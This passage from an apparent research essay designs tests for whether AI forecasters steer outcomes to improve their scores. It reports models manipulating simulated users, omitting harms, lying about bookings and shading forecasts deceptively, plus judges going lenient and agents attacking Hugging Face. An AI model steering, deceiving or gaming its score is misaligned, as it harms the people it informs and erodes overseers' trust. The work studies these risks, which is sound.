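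Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that in general neither stability nor the best achievable score implies the other. They usually consider the best score more desirable because it means the smallest loss. This makes sense for many of the systems they survey, but for an answerer the smallest loss may come from steering people. Stability is also easier to check. Developers can deploy a model, retrain it on the resulting data and see whether the model stays the same. To confirm that a model has the best achievable score, they would have to compare it with every other model they might have deployed.

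Repeated retraining is one way to reach a stable forecast. Developers publish a forecast, observe how often the event then happens, and publish that frequency as the next forecast. Suppose the fixed point is 60 per cent, the leverage is 0.25 and the first forecast is 90. The real chance is then 67.5, so the developers publish 67.5, and the following forecasts are about 61.9 and 60.5. Each round reduces the distance from 60 to a quarter of its previous value. At a leverage of 0.8, the forecasts still approach 60, though more slowly, while the score-maximising forecast would be 100.

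Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Performative Prediction* (2020), proved that it converges when the loss is well behaved enough and the data do not change too much in response to the model. They also gave a toy example in which no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. On the coast road, retraining would likewise alternate between twenty and forty minutes and never reach thirty.

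Treutlein and Hudson show in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a small difference in how developers update a model can decide which target it approaches. If developers nudge the forecast up after each successful appeal and down after each failed one, the nudges cancel on average only when the forecast equals the real chance, so training tends towards a fixed point. If they instead try out various forecasts and reinforce those that scored well, as is common in reinforcement learning, they also reward forecasts for making the outcome easier to predict, so training tends towards the score-maximising report. Selecting among trained models can reintroduce this incentive. If developers train fifty versions by nudging and keep the one with the best total score, they may select a version that steers the outcome.

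These methods also choose differently among several fixed points. In the mayoral race, a score-maximising forecaster picks 20 per cent. With retraining, the result depends on the starting forecast, and one that starts at 60 per cent stays there. That starting forecast may have determined who won the race, even though nobody steered it to improve a score.

Treutlein and Hudson warn that a model trained towards fixed points might still pursue a different objective on new questions.

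## Building a test in which the forecast changes the outcome

To turn the roof appeal into an experiment, a researcher has to choose the questions, the reader who reacts to the forecast, the reaction function and the score. She then decides what to tell the forecaster, and whether to only prompt it or also train it on its score. A limited search, mainly of papers since June 2025, found no published study that ran this test on a large language model, so guidance has to come from research on forecasting benchmarks and performative prediction, and from one small simulation.

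### Questions without leaked answers

Researchers often test forecasters by backtesting, which means asking about past events as if they were still to come. This gives quick results, but a new forecast cannot change an old event, and backtests leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is answering a settled question in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In another of the paper's examples, a web search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 still returned prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. A developer's stated cutoff date for training data also doesn't guarantee that a model has seen nothing from after that date.

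A leak could produce a false alarm in this test. A model with leaked information that the appeal had succeeded would publish a forecast near 100 per cent, as would a score-maximising forecaster with high leverage.

The event therefore has to happen after the forecast. Real appeals are the most natural choice, but they take weeks and nobody knows their reaction function in advance. Alternatively, a computer can draw the outcome at random after the forecast is made, using the probability the reaction function gives. Such an event has no answer to leak, and the researcher can run thousands in a day, but it may feel like a puzzle. A strategy game lies between the two. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes researchers who study causal forecasts in Freeciv, a clone of the game Civilization, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. In this test,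 the change could be the forecast a player sees.

Copied human forecasts are a problem even with questions about future events. Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, and a model that repeats the market price will show no shift, whatever it is inclined to do. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench, a running benchmark of questions about the future, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while resubmitting the price would have scored 70.9. Dominus points out that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, but questions that no market covers are safer.

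### The reader who reacts

If the reader is a fixed formula, the researcher knows exactly how it will react to any report and can calculate which report maximises the score. But a model that sees the formula needs only algebra to find that report, so the test reveals little about whether the model can predict people. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

Another language model can play the donor. The researcher gives it a budget, shows it the forecast and asks how much it will donate. The forecaster then has to predict how the donor model will react. However, the researcher has to measure how the donation depends on the forecast, and repeat the measurement whenever the developer updates the donor model. If the donor is a copy of the forecaster, the forecaster may also predict it much better than it would predict people.

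Paid participants are the closest substitute for the people who act on AI forecasts outside the test. Some people already do this. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says customers use its forecasts when making trading decisions. But paid participants are slow and expensive, and they differ from one another, so a pilot with a formula or a model in their place should come first.

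### Setting and checking the reaction

A straight-line reaction function is the easiest to work with, as long as its fixed point is well away from 50 per cent. Later experiments can vary its slope.

When the reaction to a forecast has a sharp threshold, the forecaster may have no honest answer to give. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast above 70 per cent is far too high because it triggers the extra care, and a forecast of 70 per cent or less is too low because it does not. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, which denies these patients the care. A researcher who used this reaction function could not measure how far a forecast was from the honest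 answer, because no forecast would be correct.

When the readers are people or models, the researcher must check that the forecast affects the outcome at all. Comparing appeals that received high forecasts with appeals that received low ones won't do, because a good forecaster gives high numbers to appeals that would have succeeded anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, instead assign forecasts at random and compare the results. If s is the sum of the two groups' success rates and d the difference between them, their estimate of the number of cases needed per group is

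N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / 2d²

If the roof appeal has a fixed point of 60 per cent and a leverage of 0.25, randomly assigned forecasts of 55 and 65 per cent would produce real chances of 58.75 and 61.25 per cent, and the formula gives a sample of about 2,950 appeals per group. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would produce chances of 47.5 and 67.5 per cent and require only about 47 appeals per group. With these sample sizes, the average result only just reaches statistical significance, so the researcher would miss the effect about half the time. She would need roughly twice as many appeals for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

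Extreme random forecasts save a lot of money, but they mislead readers. Warning participants that some numbers are random would be fairer, but would probably make them react less. If a high forecast encourages some donors and makes others think their money isn't needed, the two effects may cancel, so a null result does not prove that the forecast has no influence.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on records from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended clothes at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the "forecast" and a click as the outcome, and detected an effect in the men's data but not the women's. The effect was so small that they detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000.

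### The score, the instructions and the training

The researcher should score each forecaster on its own answers, using a proper scoring rule. A prize for the best forecaster would spoil the test, because contestants can improve their chances of winning by gambling. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted choosing his answers to win rather than to make each as accurate as possible. A model that did this would publish exaggerated probabilities even if it had no influence over events, and the researcher might mistake them for steering. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50 per cent would be no better, because a forecaster who believed the probability was 90 per cent would score the same by reporting 51.

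The quadratic and logarithmic scores are both suitable proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, which discourages reports of exactly 0 or 100. This also makes it sensitive to errors in recording outcomes, which are a risk with real events but not with computer-drawn ones.

What the researcher should tell the model depends on her question. If she says only that donors will read the forecast, the model has to notice its influence and estimate it, so an honest answer may just reflect a failure to notice. If she supplies the reaction function, she rules out that explanation but makes the test easier to recognise. If she also tells the model to maximise its score, a shifted forecast may just be obedience. That last version is still worth running as a check on ability, because a model that publishes 60 when 65 would score better probably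 can't find the better answer.

Prompting alone tests the dispositions the model already has from its developer's training. It takes few resources and works on models that outsiders cannot retrain. Hudson lists several ways a forecaster could come to steer without anyone training it to. For example, it might have learned to search for high-scoring answers, or learned to forecast from historical data and then generalised badly once its forecasts had influence. A prompted test could detect either. Training the model on its score tests whether the incentive teaches steering. If steering appears, the researcher knows that her own training can produce it, but not whether the model already had the tendency.

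### How good the forecasters are in late 2026

A weak forecaster makes the test uninformative, both because it cannot predict its readers and because its answers are noisy. At a leverage of 0.25, the score-maximising report for the roof appeal is only five points above the honest one. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of ten points, the researcher needs about 63 answers in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift. If the standard deviation is twenty points, she needs about 250.

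The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records (p = 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI). But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness. Dominus adds that, after correction for multiple tests, 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did worse than the market price they had been shown and none did better.

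Results from live tournaments mostly agree. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, found professionals still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus's model leaderboard.

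Most of these results come from specialised systems that combine several models with news searches. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A specialised system is harder to use in this test because its searches may find a market price, and any steering could come from one of several models. Whichever system the researcher picks, she should first measure its accuracy on similar questions where its forecasts can't affect the outcome.

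### Sealed forecasts

In a sealed arm, nobody reads the forecast until the event is over. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a safety design based on this principle, the counterfactual oracle, in 2017. A random draw decides whether people may read each answer. The oracle earns a score only for answers that nobody read, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers.

If a model forecasts 65 when donors will read the number and 60 when it is sealed, the five-point difference looks like steering. It is good evidence of steering only if the appeal's real chance with no forecast is also 60. Suppose the site's number reassures donors, and without it the chance is 50. An honest forecaster would answer 50 in the sealed arm and 60 in the open one, because 60 is the fixed point, the forecast that stays accurate once donors have read it. If the reader is a formula, the researcher can set the no-forecast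 chance to 60. With other readers, she has to measure it by running some appeals without publishing a forecast.

The sealed arm also works only if the model believes its forecast will stay sealed. A model that expects someone to read it anyway may try to steer the outcome in both arms, and comparing them will then not reveal the steering.

### Forecasts for each action

The researcher can ask for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take, instead of sealing the forecast. In the intensive care unit, the honest answers are 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, and both stay correct whatever the doctors decide. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this succeeds. In the simplest case, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and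 no hidden cause may influence both the action and the outcome. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much he will enjoy each restaurant, but the forecast can still affect which dish he orders there.

Conditional forecasts give the forecaster another way to influence the outcome, because the reader uses them to choose an action. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells. To adapt it to the village hall, suppose the committee can raise the money with a raffle, which has a 50 per cent chance of success, or a fête, which has a 25 per cent chance. The committee picks whichever has the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives a logarithmic score only for the forecast about the chosen action.

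If the forecaster is honest, the committee holds the raffle, and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

If it reports 20 per cent for the raffle and an honest 25 for the fête, the committee holds the fête, and the expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The lie halves the chance of mending the roof, but nobody finds out, because the raffle never takes place and every forecast that can be checked is accurate. Othman and Sandholm proved that when a single forecaster advises a reader who always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies.

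This flaw is useful to an experimenter because it produces a recognisable lie, in which the model understates the better action's chances when the worse one is easier to predict. A control version could give the raffle a 75 per cent chance and the fête 50. The better action would then also be easier to predict, so lying would not raise the forecaster's score. The control is needed because models may simply handle conditional questions badly. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at them about a year ago, apparently through some misunderstanding. Confusion alone should produce errors in both versions.

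Researchers have also looked for ways to remove the incentive to lie. If the reader sometimes picks an action at random, and the score gives more weight to rarely chosen actions, lying about any action lowers the forecaster's expected score. This is easy with a simulated committee, but a hospital can't withhold care at random. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and how often the event then happens, leaving out how unpredictable the event is. They estimate this gap from at least two outcomes for each action taken. In the raffle case, the lie would then score the same as an honest forecast.

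### Two forecasters scored against each other

Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the other's. If the committee switches to an easier event, both scores rise equally and neither forecaster gains. Suppose the first forecaster dishonestly reports 20 per cent for the raffle and the second honestly reports 50. The committee believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so it holds the raffle. The first forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.92 and the second's is −0.69, which leaves the first with a net score of about −0.22.

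Hudson proved that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, a committee that follows this rule takes the best action in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition works. Two copies of one model could still agree on the same lie. Each would score zero, as if both had been honest, although either could gain by breaking the agreement.

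Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings supplied the true probabilities of the outcomes for each action. A simulated reader with random preferences was more likely to choose actions whose forecasts looked better. Hudson then trained other networks to forecast, using a logarithmic loss, and passed the gradients, which indicate how to adjust a network to improve its score, through the reader's choice. Each adjustment therefore accounted for both the accuracy of a changed forecast and its effect on the action chosen.

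Networks trained this way without any safeguard learned to steer the reader's choices. They became the most accurate on the actions the reader chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The reader's benefit levelled off early. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action became, the more the training pushed the network to keep the reader away from that action. Networks trained in competition became more accurate on both measures, and the reader's benefit kept rising. This held whether the rival was an exact copy or a slightly different version, which Hudson made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

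In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that already steered and tried to train them to stop. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as blocking gradients through the reader's choice, which resembles training on historical data. Competition between slightly different versions removed the steering faster and more completely. The results changed little when Hudson used a quadratic score, more than two competitors, or networks first trained on historical data.

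The simulation shows that a network can learn to steer when its training rewards steering directly, and that changing how forecasts are scored can prevent or undo this. It is weak evidence about whether a language model would steer unprompted. Hudson built the reward for influence into every training step, whereas a developer cannot compute a gradient through a human donor's mind. The networks were small, and the reader was a formula that did not model suspicion. Hudson also did not compare forecasters of increasing capability, so the results do not favour either the continuity or the threshold view.

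## Testing whether a training method rewards influence

Hudson deliberately rewarded his networks for steering their readers. Developers who train a language model to predict text believe they don't reward steering, and much of the continuity view depends on that belief. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) gives the usual argument for it. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change it. Training therefore favours the continuation most likely to appear in the text, even when a different one would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

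To test whether a training method rewards influence, an experimenter can build a small environment where influence increases reward, train new learners in it, and see whether they learn to use that influence. Testing a finished model would show how it behaves, but not which part of its training caused that behavior. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) devised two such tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

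An incentive can exist without the training method revealing it to the learner. For example, a pupil could raise her mark by memorising the answer sheet, but that incentive stays hidden as long as the teacher keeps the sheet locked away. The worry is that a harmless-looking change to the training might reveal such an incentive.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the main test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. At each step it cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the reward at the next step by one point.

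| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. Over time, though, a learner that always defects earns −½ per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the present reward, so a learner passes by defecting. It fails if it mostly cooperates, because it is giving up present reward to improve its later situation.

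In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so predicting zero for each is best for the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. This raises the current round's average penalty by at least 0.25 and lowers the next round's by the full variance of the first number.

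### Which learners failed

Learners trained by ordinary methods passed both tests. Failures became common when the researchers added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and a program regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The scoring stayed the same, and the program ranked learners only by their latest score. Even so, with large populations and frequent selection, learners often gave up present reward for future reward.

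Selection can protect cooperators even when it happens after every step. Suppose five learners cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the program copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −½ because it had defected. The program then copies the higher-earning defector over the original one, and the three cooperators survive.

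A short-sighted form of Q-learning also failed, in 10 of 30 runs. This method keeps an average of past rewards for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Because the learner tends to repeat itself, its averages mostly reflect the rewards for defecting after a defection (−½) and cooperating after cooperation (0), which makes cooperation look better than it is. Krueger and colleagues had to encourage this result by giving the learner an invented memory of a bad defection and a cooperative starting point. Without those, it always defected, so the failure rate doesn't show how often the problem would occur elsewhere.

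Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of its cooperation. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training and eliminated the Q-learning failures. However, cooperation still sometimes reached 20 per cent with only ten learners and selection at every step.

### A simulated news site

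Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw were more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. Its accuracy could improve because it got better at predicting or because its readers became easier to predict.

The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with selection among 20 recommenders and 20 times without. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the site. At equal accuracy, selection changed interests more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and less when it was below that.

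Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive, which would be a small-scale example of a threshold. But readers are easier to predict when they are more alike, so some recommenders may have passed 60 per cent accuracy because their readers had already changed.

Context swapping didn't help on the news site. The researchers think this was because the copies of the site grew different from each other, so a recommender that suited one readership could be wrong for the next. A remedy that passes a unit test may therefore fail in a richer setting.

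### Other routes to influence-seeking

So a developer who selects among models can reward influence without meaning to. Hudson points out that economic competition can do the same. If customers prefer forecasting companies whose predictions come true, the surviving companies may be those whose forecasts make events more predictable, whatever their engineers intended.

Search inside the model is another route to influence, and one way that a model trained only on historical data could generalise badly to live use. Suppose training has taught a forecaster to consider several answers, estimate how each would score and publish the best. On historical questions, this is just careful forecasting. Once people read the forecasts, the same procedure can take their reactions into account, even though training never rewarded influence.

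The program that turns a model's probabilities into text can also favour predictable outcomes. Beam search, for example, keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the highest total probability. Suppose a model gives "rain" a 60 per cent chance as the next word and "sun" 40 per cent, but "rain" has ten equally likely endings and "sun" has only one. Each text with "rain" then has a probability of 6 per cent and the one with "sun" has 40 per cent, so beam search may return "sun". This preference comes from beam search, not from a distortion in the model's probabilities. If the text were a forecast that people acted on, the same preference could affect events.

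The argument from existing text also weakens when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote or influenced. janus thinks it is unclear what a model should predict when the right answer depends partly on its own behaviour.

### Do language models steer their own text?

Looking ahead is different from steering. A chess player who considers her opponent's reply may only want to predict the game better. Language models do look ahead in this sense. When one reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location before it needs them. janus and colleagues informally trained four ordinary models and four whose training didn't reward early calculations for helping with later words. The restriction reduced performance only slightly in the smallest models, which had 117 million parameters, and more as size rose to 1.5 billion, though janus gives no figures.

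In a comment on the essay, Caspar Oesterheld explained why training still does not reward such models for steering. Suppose that whenever the first word of a text is "zero", the second word is easy to predict. Training on existing text does not push the model to predict "zero" more often, because the model predicts the second word from the true first word, not from its own guess. If training instead fed the model's first guess into the second prediction, it could reward steering. Reinforcement learning on a model's complete answers does something similar.

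In an early test for steering in 2022, experimenters asked OpenAI models to choose with equal probability between two statements labelled A and B. One statement was sometimes false or offensive, and three of four models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to avoid its label. The experimenters first took this as a sign of foresight, since choosing the label might require the model to repeat the statement. They later realised that a model might avoid the label simply because it appeared next to offensive words in the prompt.

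They also suggested a cleaner test. Suppose that in the training text an odd symbol follows the word "this" once in 10,000 times, and a long row of a's always follows the symbol. A model that steers towards text that is easy to predict would produce the symbol after "this" more often than once in 10,000 times. Finding such cases in a real training set would take a lot of work, but an experimenter could plant them in the training text of a small model.

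### Fine-tuning a language model in the game

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (Krueger, 2023) proposes testing language models with the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter could describe the game in a prompt, but would then have to tell the model its goal, and the result might depend on the wording. Krueger preferred to fine-tune the model in the game, using reinforcement learning that counts only the present reward. If the model still cooperated, he would consider this fairly strong evidence that it was malign and would advise against deploying it.

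A commenter objected that the model might only be imitating an agent that plans ahead, since its training text contains many such agents. The reply was that experimenters could run the test in a setting very unlike the training text, perhaps in an invented language, and check that simple imitation no longer works. This would help, but a model that handles the language poorly may cooperate by mistake. Krueger also warned that a capable model might recognise the game, because the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

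The Q-learning result shows that a learning algorithm can produce cooperation by itself, so the experimenter should also train a fresh network with the same algorithm as a control. If both the fresh network and the language model cooperate, the language model's earlier training is probably not the cause.

### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models directly on whether forecasts came true. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, had two models make a pair of forecasts for each of about 9,400 settled questions, then trained them to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome. One model's average squared error fell from 0.212 to 0.197, while a control trained on randomly ranked pairs stayed at 0.212.

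This ranking encourages exaggeration even when nobody reads the forecasts. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, the higher of two forecasts wins 70 per cent of the time, no matter how high both are. The trained model did make more forecasts that were almost exactly right, and slightly more that were badly wrong.

A proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibrated forecasts either. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model with the quadratic score. The standard version of their algorithm rescales the scores for each question, which shrinks the rare, heavy penalties that should discourage overconfidence. Under that version, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were within ten points of 0 or 100, compared with 7.9 per cent without the rescaling. Such overconfidence could be mistaken for steering, so tests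 of these models need sealed forecasts for comparison.

In both projects, the training questions were already settled. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained three small models on questions whose outcomes were not yet known. Each evening the models forecast up to 500 events due the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The following evening, the program retrieved the outcomes and used them to update the models. Accuracy generally improved over eight days. A forecast made before an event could in principle affect it, but a research model's forecast will not change the temperature in Dallas.

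Even if people acted on the forecasts, this method could remove the usual reward for steering. The model makes four forecasts for each question, and training compares each score with the average of the four. If the real chance is q, the expected squared penalty for a forecast p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term draws a score-maximising forecaster away from a fixed point. If the developer publishes only one of the four forecasts, all four are scored against the same outcome. The second term is then equal for all of them and doesn't affect the comparison, so training favours a fixed point. If each forecast instead influenced a separate roof appeal, the second term would affect the comparison again. Selecting models by their total score could also have this effect.

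*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the usual guarantee of a strictly proper score also holds for training on a series of forecasts made at successive dates, but the proof covers only resolved questions.

### Training on users' reactions

Training chat assistants on users' ratings rewards influence much more directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used ratings from simulated users to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been safety-trained. In one scenario, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action.

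In a therapy scenario, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in gullible users, even when just 2 per cent of users were gullible. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of a booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. These results count against the view that influence-seeking grows visibly.

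The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. Still, the experiment shows that a small model can learn to steer people when training rewards it for their reactions and those reactions are easy to predict. It also limits the persistence claim, because the model behaved well in most scenarios before the new training and badly afterwards. A developer who changes the training method between two generations cannot rely on the first generation's record, even if the second is no more capable.

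## Giving the answerer more leverage step by step

Researchers testing a blood-pressure drug give patients different doses, including none, and check whether blood pressure falls further as the dose rises. A researcher can test an AI answerer the same way, by asking one model the same questions repeatedly while raising its leverage in fixed steps, from none to decisive.

Comparing only two levels of leverage, none and some, could be misleading because a model may react to any mention of consequences. *Context Over Content* (2026) used three AI models as judges of other models' answers and told them, in three different ways, that their verdicts would have consequences. The judges became more lenient in at least 58 of 72 comparisons. In those comparisons alone, they flagged an average of about 17 per cent fewer unsafe answers. One explanation in the paper is that mentioning consequences of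 any kind makes a judge avoid conflict. In a test with several levels of leverage, a model like this would change its behaviour at the first increase but not at later ones.

### A scale for the roof appeal

Suppose the appeal to mend the village hall roof has a hundred simulated donors. Donors who haven't seen the forecast give 60 per cent of the time, and donors who have seen it give with a probability equal to the forecast. A computer picks one donor at random, and that donor's choice decides whether the appeal succeeds. If 25 donors see the forecast, raising it by ten points raises the real chance of success by 2.5 points, so the leverage is 0.25.

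The researcher can show the forecast to 0, 10, 25, 40, 60 or 90 donors. The fixed point is 60 per cent at every step, so an honest answer stays the same. She tells the model how often similar appeals succeed without a forecast and how many donors will see its forecast, but leaves it to work out how they will react.

If all hundred donors see the forecast, the leverage is decisive and any number the model publishes will be correct. Moving the forecast from 60 to 100 then doesn't make it less accurate, and there is no single honest answer to compare it with. Researchers can still use this step to see which outcome a model picks when it has a free choice, but they should report it separately from the other steps.

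### Three kinds of leverage

In the roof appeal, the model has leverage because readers act on its answer. An answer can also affect its own grade without changing the event. Suppose the appeal closes £50 short, with a cheque in the post, and the treasurer who decides whether it met its target has read the forecast. If he tends to follow the forecast in doubtful cases, a confident forecast raises its own chance of being graded correct. The researcher could vary how often he follows it. With a chat assistant, she could vary how much the grade depends on the user's approval rather than on accuracy.

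A model may also have tools that can change the outcome, such as an email account or money to donate. The scale is then a list of permissions, perhaps starting with reading the donor list and ending with writing to everyone on it.

These kinds of leverage need separate scales because their units don't match. Leverage over donors can be measured in points of real chance, but giving the user's approval a quarter of the marks can't, and neither can permission to send ten emails. A model may also respond to one kind and ignore another. If the researcher gave it more readers and a treasurer more willing to follow its answers at the same time, she could not tell which change had affected its answers.

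A model with tools is also no longer a pure answerer. If it had an email account, it could publish an honest forecast of 60%, then write to donors until the real chance was 80%. The forecast would show no shift when published, even though the model had influenced the event. Much of the case for answerers depends on withholding such tools, so misuse of the email account would be evidence about agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly interested in how they were scored. Those agents had tools, so the incident is weak evidence about a system that can only answer.

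### Running the test

The researcher asks each question in a fresh conversation so the model cannot compare its answers at different steps. She also puts the questions and steps in random order. If she ran all the low-leverage questions in the first week and the developer updated the model in the second, a change caused by the update might look like an effect of leverage.

She then pairs every answer with the same model's answer to a zero-leverage version of the question. The two versions should differ only in how many donors will see the forecast, so the zero version also mentions the forecast and its readers but says that 0 of the 100 will see it. Boeken and colleagues call an event like the one in the zero version forecast-invariant, meaning its probability is the same whatever the model publishes, so it has exactly one correct forecast.

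With human donors, she cannot run the same appeal twice, so she has to assign different appeals to different steps at random. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used a similar design with 817 markets on a betting site. In each market they placed a bet that raised or lowered the price by five points, or did nothing. The effects were still visible after 60 days, and the untouched markets showed how much prices drifted on their own. Rasooly and Rozzi did not study whether changing the forecasts changed the events.

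Before the test begins, the researcher should commit to counting a change in forecast as positive when it goes in the direction that would improve the score, and as negative otherwise. A plain average could miss a real shift. If half the appeals had a fixed point of 60 per cent and half had one of 40, a score-maximising forecaster with some leverage would raise its forecasts for the first group and lower them for the second, and the average change would be zero. Averaging the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction, could show a shift where there was none. If the paired differences were pure noise with a standard deviation of ten points, their average size would still be about eight points.

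The experimenter has to name her main comparison in advance, for example leverage of 0.4 against zero. If she tests six steps separately and reports whichever looks best, the chance of at least one false alarm may be as high as 26 per cent instead of 5.

Finally, she repeats the whole test on increasingly capable models, so she can later fit a curve across them. Models from one family that differ mainly in size are best, because training can change behaviour on its own. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases on one benchmark, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 per cent. Someone who ranked the two by capability might mistake the effect of that training for that of capability.

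### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends on the smallest shift the researcher wants to detect, d, and the standard deviation of the paired differences, s:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of size d. If s is ten points and d is two, then n = 7.84 × 100 / 4 = 196 questions. The standard error of the average shift is about 0.71 points, so an average shift above 1.4 points is significant.

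Comparing two models takes more questions, because each model's average has its own error. Suppose a weak model shifts by one point and a strong one by three. To detect this two-point difference with the same reliability, the researcher needs 392 questions for each model, twice as many as before.

| Size to detect, in points | Questions to detect a shift in one model | Questions per model to detect a difference between two |
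|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 63 |
| 2 | 196 | 392 |
| 1.25 | 502 | 1,004 |
| 1 | 784 | 1,568 |

The row for 1.25 points matters because a perfect score-maximiser moves only that far at a leverage of 0.1 when the fixed point is 60, so low steps need many questions. A researcher with a small budget should drop some of the low steps before she cuts the number of questions at the higher ones.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of appeals needed. Suppose answers to different appeals have a standard deviation of 20 points, mostly because the appeals themselves differ. Detecting a two-point shift without pairing would take about 1,570 appeals at each step. Pairing cancels out the differences between appeals, so 196 are enough if s, the standard deviation of the paired differences, is ten points.

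These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the researcher writes them in batches of 20 from the same template, and the shifts within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, she needs 2.9 times as many questions, or about 570 instead of 196. She should also estimate s in a pilot, because doubling s quadruples the number of questions she needs.

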